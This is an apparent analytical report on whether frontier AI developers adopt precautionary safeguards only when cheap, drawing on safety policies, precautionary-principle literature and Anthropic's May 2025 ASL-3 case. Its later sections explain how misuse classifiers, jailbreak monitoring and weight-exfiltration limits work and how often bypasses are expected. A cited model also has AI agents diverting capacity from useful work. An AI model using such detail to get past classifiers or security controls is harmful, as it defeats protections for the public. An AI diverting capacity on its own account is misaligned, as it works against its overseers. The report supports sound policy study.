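# Are precautionary AI safeguards adopted only when they are cheap?

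## The question, the safety policies and the kinds of cost

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish safety policies. These policies name dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards the company will apply once a model has them. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied such safeguards to models although their tests had neither shown that the models had these abilities nor ruled it out. This is precautionary activation, which means applying the safeguards for a level of ability before anyone has established that the model has reached it.

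Critics suspect that the companies found this easy because it was cheap. Filtering out a narrow band of questions about weapons costs a large company little and doesn't delay its launch. They think no company would ever have halted training or withheld a finished model on the same uncertain evidence. If the critics are right, the policies protect least against the risks that are expensive to guard against, and those may well be the largest.

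The strong form of the suspicion is that a developer with ambiguous evidence will take a precaution only if it costs little relative to the company's revenue and delays neither training nor release. One clear exception would refute this, but the developer would have to have given up substantial revenue, time or competitive position because of evidence that was still ambiguous at the time. A company that holds back a new model while it lacks the computing power to serve it, or while it faces pressure from a government, is not a clear exception because it has other reasons to wait.

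The weak form of the claim is only that developers want stronger evidence before making a more costly response. A single expensive precaution is consistent with that. It would count against the claim if developers repeatedly made costly responses on evidence no stronger than the evidence that had earlier prompted cheap ones.

Both forms have support from inside the industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, did not believe that any leading company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of such a policy. That is close to the strong form, though it allows for short delays. Karnofsky also recommended seeking the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", which is the weak form stated as advice.

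### How a threshold policy works

The policies are built on if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have a certain protection in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) details one example, a model able to walk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The "if" is a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines these thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new, robust protections.

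Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, shows how the parts fit together. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model notably more capable than the last one tested gets a full assessment, in which staff do four things: map the ways an attacker could use it, test a version without its safety training, try to get as much out of it as a realistic attacker could, and forecast how much its scores might rise with better techniques before the next assessment. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether staff have made the case that the model is safely below the threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the policy requires AI Safety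 Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include deployment measures against misuse and security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure. The company first runs automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can declare the threshold crossed or not crossed, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the company's board can reverse. At both companies, an executive responsible for revenue also decides what the test results mean. According to the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and the plan may include pausing deployment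 or development.

### Why the tests leave the question open

Tests often fail to establish whether a model is dangerous, partly because they measure proxies for the danger. A company can't let novices build a weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so OpenAI's biological tests ask the model for sensitive information about five stages of the process, from the first idea to the weapon's release. A high score shows that the model can supply information an attacker would need, but not that a beginner would succeed in the lab. A low score is also inconclusive, because better prompting or software tools might have raised it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic left a margin for techniques that might appear in the months after testing, and for the possibility that someone steals the model in the meantime.

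Further study does not always settle whether a model's risk is high or low. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after more research that included a large randomised controlled trial, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the gap between those two positions a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. Anthropic (2026) reported a similar problem with the threshold for automating AI research. It judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than the company would like.

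Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if staff could not show that a model was below the threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. That meant upgrading to ASL-3 and testing again to confirm that the model did not need the level above. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but could not rule out the risk either.

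OpenAI's framework contains no such default. It commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and it calls for extra protection during development for models that have reached, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach, the highest level. It has no "cannot rule out" category. OpenAI used that phrase in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) about Astra, a then unreleased model, and responded to the uncertainty by tightening security and pausing internal work that did not meet the stricter requirements. But the framework left OpenAI more room to decide than Anthropic's policy would have.

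Cost can also affect a company's decisions earlier, when it judges what its evidence shows. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the abilities that would have triggered its most expensive requirements, though he maintains that the company made no unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund report the same incentive as one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy. This makes the suspicion harder to test, because if a company never admits that its evidence is ambiguous, it never has to refuse the costly response, and there is no refusal on record. A fair test has to examine the evidence in each case as well as the company's response.

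### High and Critical

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, which differ in when safeguards must be ready. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

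OpenAI requires a model rated High to have adequate safeguards against misuse before release. The model also needs security controls during development, but its training can continue. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. The Critical rating is a much larger burden because it affects training itself, and so every later model that builds on the one being trained. With a High rating, a company can finish training while it builds the safeguards, and at worst it releases the model late.

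Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because the framework also requires High models in that category to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful action by the model on its own account, before large-scale use inside the company. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over this clause. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, and argued that the misalignment safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It called its own wording ambiguous. The framework mentions long-range autonomy where it describes the risk but doesn't make it a condition where it lists the safeguards, so the critics' reading fits the text better. The episode also shows how a developer can accept a finding about a model and still avoid the more burdensome requirements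 that follow from it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so the length of a halt depends partly on how demanding a standard it chooses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards do not say what level of assurance is enough. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), eleven days after it had said that Astra might be at Critical. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was arguing for structured safety documentation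 as a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, missing deployment safeguards could restrict the sale of a model but not its training. But if a model was as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic undertook to pause its training until its weights were secured to that standard. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its broader promise to pause.

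### What the responses cost

A developer with ambiguous evidence has a range of responses open to it, here in rough order of cost.

| Response | What it does | What the developer mainly gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Smaller models read what goes into or comes out of the main model and block or flag dangerous content | Computing power, some legitimate requests |
| Weight security | Protects the weights against theft | Engineering time, convenience for researchers |
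| Restricted access | Offers the model, or its riskiest abilities, only to selected users | Part of the sales |
| Delayed release | Holds the launch until safeguards are ready | Sales during the delay, some lead over rivals |
| Withheld release | Keeps a finished model off the general market | Most of the model's sales |
| Paused training | Stops work on the next model | Time on every later model, ground lost to rivals |

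The order can change from case to case. A week's delay may well cost less than a security programme that occupies a tenth of the staff.

Developers report computing costs more precisely than other kinds of cost. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the first version of Anthropic's classifiers on 5,000 conversations from its chat service. The classifiers refused a further 0.38% of them, about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that the extra refusals and computing had limited the system's viability. Their replacement screens every exchange with a detector that reads the main model's internal activity and needs very little computing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second check, which needs more. The new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges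 on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its extra computing at about 1%.

That fall in price suggests that committing to a safeguard can make it cheap, even if companies also commit to safeguards because they are cheap. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because Anthropic's policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that the plan for blocking misuse is settled, while the companies are much less on track against weight theft and misalignment, which its author thinks are far larger problems. Progress has come where the safeguards are cheap, which could mean that cost decided what companies did. But those safeguards are also technically easier, and the record so far does not show whether cost or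 difficulty explains the progress.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a comparable estimate for monitoring the company's own models during training and testing, an overhead of roughly 20% of the monitored inference computing (the computing that runs a model). The one-line summary in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) shortens this to "about 20% of compute overhead", which a reader could easily mistake for a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. Neither company says how much money its percentages represent.

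Engineering work is harder to quantify. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of its employees. There is no equivalent estimate for classifiers, but Karnofsky describes the work as building them into production systems, keeping them cheap to run, handling complaints and requests for exemption, and getting partners who sell the models to run the same checks. Developers publish rates of over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, but an average across all traffic is a poor guide to how often biologists or security researchers are blocked because their ordinary work resembles an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, but did not estimate how often.

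Some of this attention to cost is in the policies themselves. Anthropic committed to choosing, among interim safeguards that met its safety criteria, those that least changed the customer's experience, and OpenAI's advisory group aims for measures "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Neither clause supports the suspicion that safeguards are adopted only when they are cheap, since both concern the least disruptive way to meet a fixed standard. Another provision comes closer to supporting it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to making a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards, but, as Williams and Freund note, only if it can do so at comparable cost.

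Most of the cost of the expensive responses comes from lost sales, delay and ground lost to rivals, which outsiders usually have to estimate. Developers sometimes say how long a delay lasted. OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models and spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. To convert two weeks into money, outsiders have to guess when the model would otherwise have gone on sale and how much of the lost revenue was only delayed. Ground lost to rivals is even harder to measure, because it depends on what competitors did with the time, and much of their work is secret. Anthropic based its main argument for no longer promising to pause on this loss of ground.

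## When uncertain evidence justifies a costly response

A developer that rejects an expensive precaution may be protecting its profits, or it may have weighed the precaution fairly and found that it costs more than it saves. Telling these apart requires a standard for what a developer should do when it can't establish whether a model is dangerous. The simplest standard compares the expected cost of taking the precaution with the expected cost of going without it.

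### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if it is, r the share of that loss that a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

The left-hand side is the loss that the measure prevents on average. The condition can hold without proof of danger, because a small p can justify a large C if L is large enough. But a developer choosing among several measures has to judge a more expensive one by what it adds to a cheaper one. If the cheaper measure prevents a share r₁ of the loss at cost C₁, and the more expensive one prevents a share r₂ at cost C₂, the more expensive one is worth choosing over the cheaper one only if p × (r₂ − r₁) × L > C₂ − C₁.

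Suppose, using invented figures, that testing leaves a 10% chance that a new model could help someone carry out a devastating attack, and that the loss would be $50 billion if it could. Releasing the model without safeguards then has an expected loss of $5 billion. Classifiers would prevent 80% of that loss and cost $0.1 billion. Withholding the model would prevent all of it and cost $2 billion, mostly in lost sales. Compared with releasing the model without safeguards, both measures are easily worth their cost, since classifiers reduce the expected loss by $4 billion and withholding reduces it by $5 billion. But if a developer can use classifiers, withholding the model instead prevents only another $1 billion of expected loss and costs another $1.9 billion, so the developer should release the model with classifiers.

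Now suppose no classifier works, perhaps because the dangerous requests look just like legitimate ones. Withholding the model then costs $2 billion and saves $5 billion, so the developer should withhold it. The evidence and the possible loss are the same as before, and only the cheap substitute is gone. A developer that releases a model is therefore not acting in bad faith if a cheap safeguard already removes most of the risk.

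### Whose loss the developer counts

Suppose the developer counts only the tenth of the loss that it would bear itself, instead of the whole loss as before. Classifiers would then save it $0.4 billion, still four times their cost, so it would adopt them. Withholding the model would save it at most $0.5 billion and cost $2 billion, so it would release the model even if no classifier worked.

Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability of danger at which each measure is worth taking in this example.

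| Measure | Developer that counts the whole loss | Developer that counts a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Withholding, where no classifier works | 4% | 40% |
| Withholding, where classifiers work | 19% | Never |

Even the developer that counts the whole loss wants much stronger evidence to withhold a model than to install a classifier. The weak form of the suspicion, that developers ask for more evidence before a more costly response, is therefore true even of a perfectly conscientious company, so confirming it would not discredit any developer.

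At a 10% chance of danger, both developers install classifiers and release the model, so an observer can't tell them apart from that decision alone. Their decisions differ when there is no cheap substitute for withholding the model. One developer then withholds it at any probability above 4%, while the other releases it until the probability reaches 40%. Ambiguous evidence could easily put the probability between those figures, so observers can learn the most about a developer's motives from cases in which it had no cheap alternative.

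The one-tenth share is also invented, but there are good reasons to think the true share is below one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this for firms that deploy AI and risk a security breach. If outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the expected damage to society is (1 + e) × p × L, where p is the probability of a breach and L is the firm's own loss. If the firm bears a tenth of the damage, e is 9.

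A developer's fear of its own ruin doesn't fully correct its judgement either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to deploy a very powerful system, where a failure by either would ruin both. Suppose deployment requires a $10 billion investment and has a 90% chance of going well, and failure would cost each company $50 billion (figures again invented). In the winner-takes-all version of the model, a company that counts only its own losses deploys once the prize exceeds about $16.7 billion. If it counted both companies' losses, it would deploy only above about $22.2 billion. Counting any harm to the public would raise that threshold further.

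Other models find a similar gap that doesn't depend on a single dramatic failure. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), when many investors expand, they bid up wages and add to a risk they share, and AI agents respond by diverting more of the new capacity away from useful work. Extra capacity therefore returns less to society than to the investor. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that sells access to a model to several competing firms. The company may underinvest in safety because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit, but that part still gives it a reason to invest even if accidents don't harm its reputation. Tsoy's model covers failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophes.

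None of this work measures the share for a frontier developer. The cost side of the rule is no easier to estimate. Sales that a company loses to a rival are a cost to the company but not necessarily to society, so withholding a model looks more costly to the company than it is to society. But the company's accounts also leave out what users lose when they go without a useful model.

### The precautionary principle

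The expected-cost rule requires a value for p, which is uncertain when the evidence is ambiguous. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how to act under such uncertainty, mostly over environmental hazards. Their debate concerns the precautionary principle, the idea that one should guard against a serious harm before science has established that it will happen.

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is a much-quoted version of the precautionary principle. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A cost-effective measure can be expensive, so this wording does not give states permission to stop at cheap precautions. In the invented example, withholding the model costs $2 billion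 and is still good value where no classifier works.

Some precautionary principles require only low-cost measures. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes one that underlies much of the work on AI welfare. It calls for measures to minimise suffering in any system with a significant probability of sentience, but mandates only policies with a relatively low cost. Critics allege that AI companies limit their safety measures in the same way, but in AI welfare the limit is an openly stated rule. The paper's objection is that nobody can apply the principle with confidence if nobody can confidently place a system above or below the probability threshold. The same objection would apply to a capability threshold.

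Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio text, as sensible, particularly when precaution costs relatively little. The article criticizes a strong version, under which regulators must act on any scientifically plausible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein's main complaint is that this version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Long trials for new medicines protect patients from bad drugs but also deprive them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes the related point that never building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would avoid its harms but also forgo its benefits.

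Sunstein says those who apply the weak version of the precautionary principle should match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might support more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. This resembles Karnofsky's advice to seek the most risk reduction per unit of business pain. As a guide to AI, however, Sunstein's scale is incomplete because it leaves out the size of the possible loss. Sunstein recognises elsewhere in the article that size matters, saying that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. If the possible loss is large enough, even weak evidence can justify much more than research.

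Defenders of strong precaution dispute the claim that it can never give guidance. Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* argues that the principle doesn't ignore trade-offs, and that it shifts the burden of proof to firms, requiring them to research the hazards of their products before anyone is harmed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy placed a similar burden on the company's own staff. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom evenly balanced. These replies address the objection about guidance but don't settle how much a developer should give up for precaution.

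Gardiner (2004) tries to identify when precaution is plainly rational, using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule, since following it would mean giving up an enormous likely gain to avoid a slightly worse worst case. Gardiner therefore restricts it to situations that meet three conditions taken from the philosopher John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would forgo, and they face outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner argues that climate change qualifies, partly because stabilising emissions would cost "only" 2% of world output.

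In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any rule would recommend a precaution that is sure to avert catastrophe at minimal cost, so Gardiner's core gives no guidance when the cost is higher. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection, that the varied precautions used in navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle does.

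If Steel's criticism is right, the best-defended version of the principle justifies only the cheap safeguards that companies adopt anyway. The criticism is a little unfair to Gardiner's 2004 wording, though. Two per cent of world output is a vast sum, and Gardiner calls it small only relative to a possible catastrophe. By that measure, an AI company could lose billions of dollars and still meet the condition. But a company that believes its models will bring enormous benefits cares about the gains it would forgo, so it would deny that the condition holds.

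Steel's own version of the precautionary principle has three parts. First, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. Second, each application must specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. Third, the precaution must be proportionate, which means it must be both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the reasoning that supports it doesn't also rule it out, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

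Unlike the expected-cost rule, Steel's approach sets a safety target first and uses cost only to choose among the safeguards that meet it. In the invented example, classifiers would let through a fifth of the loss. If the target allows that, efficiency favours classifiers. If it doesn't, the developer should withhold the model, even though the last $1 billion of protection costs $1.9 billion. But withholding a model, or pausing the training of the next one, would fail Steel's consistency test if it let a less careful rival take the lead and made the same catastrophe just as likely. Anthropic's main argument for no longer promising to pause has this form.

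Steel also argues from history, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Long and damaging delays in responding to hazards have been common, whereas many supposed excesses of precaution turn out to be mild, such as a warning label on saccharin products. Steel attributes this pattern to a standing bias that arises when an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or far off. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. An AI company judging its own model is in much the same position as the influential party, which is a reason to treat its estimate of p with some suspicion, but not to assume that the estimate is wrong.

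One can also accept the probabilities and still give bad outcomes extra weight. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% risk of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this attitude, which it calls risk-avoidance, as a better foundation for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Modest risk-avoidance would change the answer in the invented example. A developer that treated the 10% chance of danger as if it were 20% would value the extra protection from withholding at $2 billion, just above its extra cost.

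### Keeping options open

A developer can also delay a model's release to learn more. Delay is costly too, but it can be justified when withholding the model permanently is not. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists the basis for this argument. Nobody can restore an ancient forest once loggers clear it. If people may later learn how valuable the forest was, leaving it standing has extra value because it preserves the choice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

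Suppose that in the invented example a short delay would settle whether the model is dangerous. A developer that counted the whole loss would then withhold the model if it were dangerous and release it without safeguards if it were not. Its expected cost, before counting the cost of the delay, would be a tenth of $2 billion, or $0.2 billion. Releasing immediately with classifiers would have an expected cost of $1.1 billion: $0.1 billion for the classifiers and $1 billion for the harm they fail to stop. This developer would therefore pay up to $0.9 billion for the delay. A developer that counted only a tenth of the loss would pay no more than $0.09 billion, because it would release the model with classifiers even if it knew the model was dangerous. The two developers can therefore make different decisions about a delay that provides real information, even when a cheap safeguard exists.

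The argument depends on learning something. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's case, the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some information about AI models also arrives this way, including the results of laboratory studies and outside evaluations. Other information comes only from watching people use a model, and a developer that waits won't get it. More time doesn't always settle the matter either, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.

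Whether a company can reverse the outcome also matters. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack. The effects of delay can also be irreversible, since a developer that loses its lead may never regain it. More generally, the OECD says that policy costs can be as irreversible as the damage the policies are meant to avoid.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the case for stopping early much further. It argues that governments should set conservative limits and halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because no one can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. It considers cheaper plans but favors one that could prevent superintelligence. This argument supports a halt that binds everyone. The expected-cost rule gives a company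 less reason to stop alone, because others may build the same system and stopping would then prevent a smaller share of the loss (a smaller r).

### What each explanation predicts

Developers may have acted as they did in 2025 and 2026 because they judged the response proportionate, because it served their own interests, because they were following a rule they had written down, or because they were reacting to an incident. These four explanations lead to different expectations.

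| Explanation | Where a cheap safeguard exists | Where none exists | Further signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate judgement | Adopts it and seldom goes further | Accepts a large cost on ambiguous evidence if the possible loss is large enough | Pays for delays that bring information |
| Self-interest | Adopts it | Carries on unless its own losses would be large | Judges the evidence too weak whenever acting on it would be expensive |
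| Obedience to a written rule | Adopts it when the rule requires it | Pays what the rule requires and no more | Conduct changes when the text changes |
| Reaction to an incident | Adopts it after the incident | May accept a large cost, but only after the incident | Equally strong earlier evidence brought no response |

A written rule can explain a company's decision only if it is specific enough to require that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company's framework for promising to pause development "when necessary" without specifying what would trigger a pause. A company could follow such a rule without ever pausing, so any pause would reflect its judgement at the time. A pause required by a specific rule is better evidence that the company was following the rule, but companies write their own rules and can change them. Self-interest becomes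 a less likely explanation if a developer keeps a burdensome requirement it could have removed, and a more likely one if it weakens the requirement shortly before it would apply.

Incidents are harder to interpret because a serious breach can be good evidence of danger. A proportionate developer would raise its estimate of p and might then be right to adopt a costly safeguard it had previously rejected. A self-interested developer might do the same, because the breach can also attract regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity, which increase the share of future losses it expects to bear. The developer's behavior before the incident is more informative. If it had carried on after its tests gave a similar warning, the incident probably changed what it stood to lose more than what it knew about the model.

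## Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it did so because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests.

### What the tests showed

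Anthropic based its decision on the risk from biological weapons, one of the four kinds of weapon that the threshold covers. The clearest number came from an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute found no such trial at the six other companies it examined.

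*Primers • Claude 4*, a technical summary of the model, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The second score is 2.53 times the first. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk, so the result was under the limit, but too close for the company to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. If the true scores lay at opposite ends of their margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so a trial this small could hardly have settled whether the model was over the limit.

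Other results were mixed. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model also covers questioning by outside experts, long virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that the experts saw substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a bioweapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On short computational biology tasks, it did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released in February.

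Anthropic did rule out that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched alongside Opus 4, had reached the threshold. People using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as those without it. With margins of error as wide as those for Opus 4, the true ratio could also have been above 2.8, so the trial alone doesn't explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently. Anthropic also cited evidence that Opus 4 was much better at virus acquisition tasks, worried the expert testers more and used tools more skilfully. Its judgement was reasonable but not conclusive, and it let the company avoid the cost of applying the new safeguards to Sonnet 4.

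Anthropic said it was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might return the model to the older ASL-2 protections. It had ruled out only the need for ASL-4, the next level up. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) called the possibility of AI helping individuals to build such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that its modelling suggested a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID. The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted the remark in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025).

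Anthropic had already decided, soon after launching Sonnet 3.7, to protect its next top model even if it had not yet established the need, so these results did not prompt the decision. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were necessary and to start learning from their use. Version 2.2 of its policy would have required the same response once the tests proved inconclusive, so it is unclear from this episode whether Anthropic was following its rule or its own judgement.

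### Classifiers, review and exemptions

The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that classify uses of the model as prohibited, clearly permissible, or permissible but close to dangerous. A language model then generated example requests and answers of each kind, and Anthropic trained smaller models on these examples to tell the three kinds apart.

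In the design that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025, an input classifier screens the user's request. If the request passes, the main model begins its answer, and at each token (a word or piece of a word) an output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set level, the system cuts the answer off. The classifier has to assess unfinished text because a company can't take back words that a user has already seen.

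A classifier with a lower cut-off blocks more dangerous answers but also more legitimate ones. Sharma and colleagues chose the cut-offs that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits, such as an extra half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations. Anthropic's launch classifiers were smaller than an earlier version it had tested in a large public challenge, and they had a lower target for false alarms. The safeguard was therefore a small burden partly by design, but Anthropic warned that these choices might also make it less robust.

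More powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. They can take longer and use more computing because no user is waiting, but they can't stop an answer as it appears. Anthropic uses them to find harmful exchanges that the live classifiers missed, and to measure how often those classifiers block legitimate ones. It also pays outside researchers to report weaknesses, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for methods of defeating the safeguards. When Anthropic learns of a weakness, it retrains the classifiers. Building a new one takes under an hour and testing it takes an hour or two, but deploying it can take days.

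Some legitimate users, such as certain biology laboratories, need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic can exempt them from some of the blocking. Staff first check by hand that the organisation is genuine, has followed Anthropic's usage rules and protects its own systems. Anthropic keeps monitoring exempt users and can switch the classifiers back on for them.

Anthropic expected effective, publicly known methods of defeating the classifiers to exist on no more than 10–20% of days. Taken literally, that would keep the main route to misuse closed the rest of the time. An attacker who needs weeks of help would fare worse than those figures suggest, but the company claimed less protection against one who needs only brief help. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

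Anthropic had also chosen how demanding a standard to meet. Its policy called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, and the company acknowledged that one could read this as requiring wider coverage or more certainty. It rejected that reading partly because it would entail "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". The expected-cost rule would support the same reasoning. But because Anthropic considered cost when it interpreted the policy, the written policy did not by itself determine how much compliance would cost.

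### Keeping the weights from thieves

Classifiers can't stop someone who has stolen the model's weights, because the thief can run the model on other computers without the classifiers. To prevent theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. Anthropic noted that most of these are established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

One group of controls limits access to the weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account can't reach the weights through that account alone.

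Other controls limit which software can run near the weights. Staff computers run only programs on an approved list. Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature showing who made them.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because a large model is a very large file. If the weights took up one terabyte (an invented figure), a thief could copy them in under two minutes at ten gigabytes a second, but would need more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, giving the company much longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary at launch and expected to tighten them until a thief could hardly finish before the company detected the theft.

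### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic never published an overhead figure for the classifiers it launched with Opus 4, writing only that tests before launch pointed to "moderate compute overhead". The best guide to what "moderate" meant is the January paper, in which Sharma and colleagues used the same word for an overhead of 23.7%. The figure for Opus 4 was probably lower, because the paper's classifiers guarded a mid-sized model, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the compute needed to run a large one. The overhead also applied to only part of the company's traffic, since Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2.

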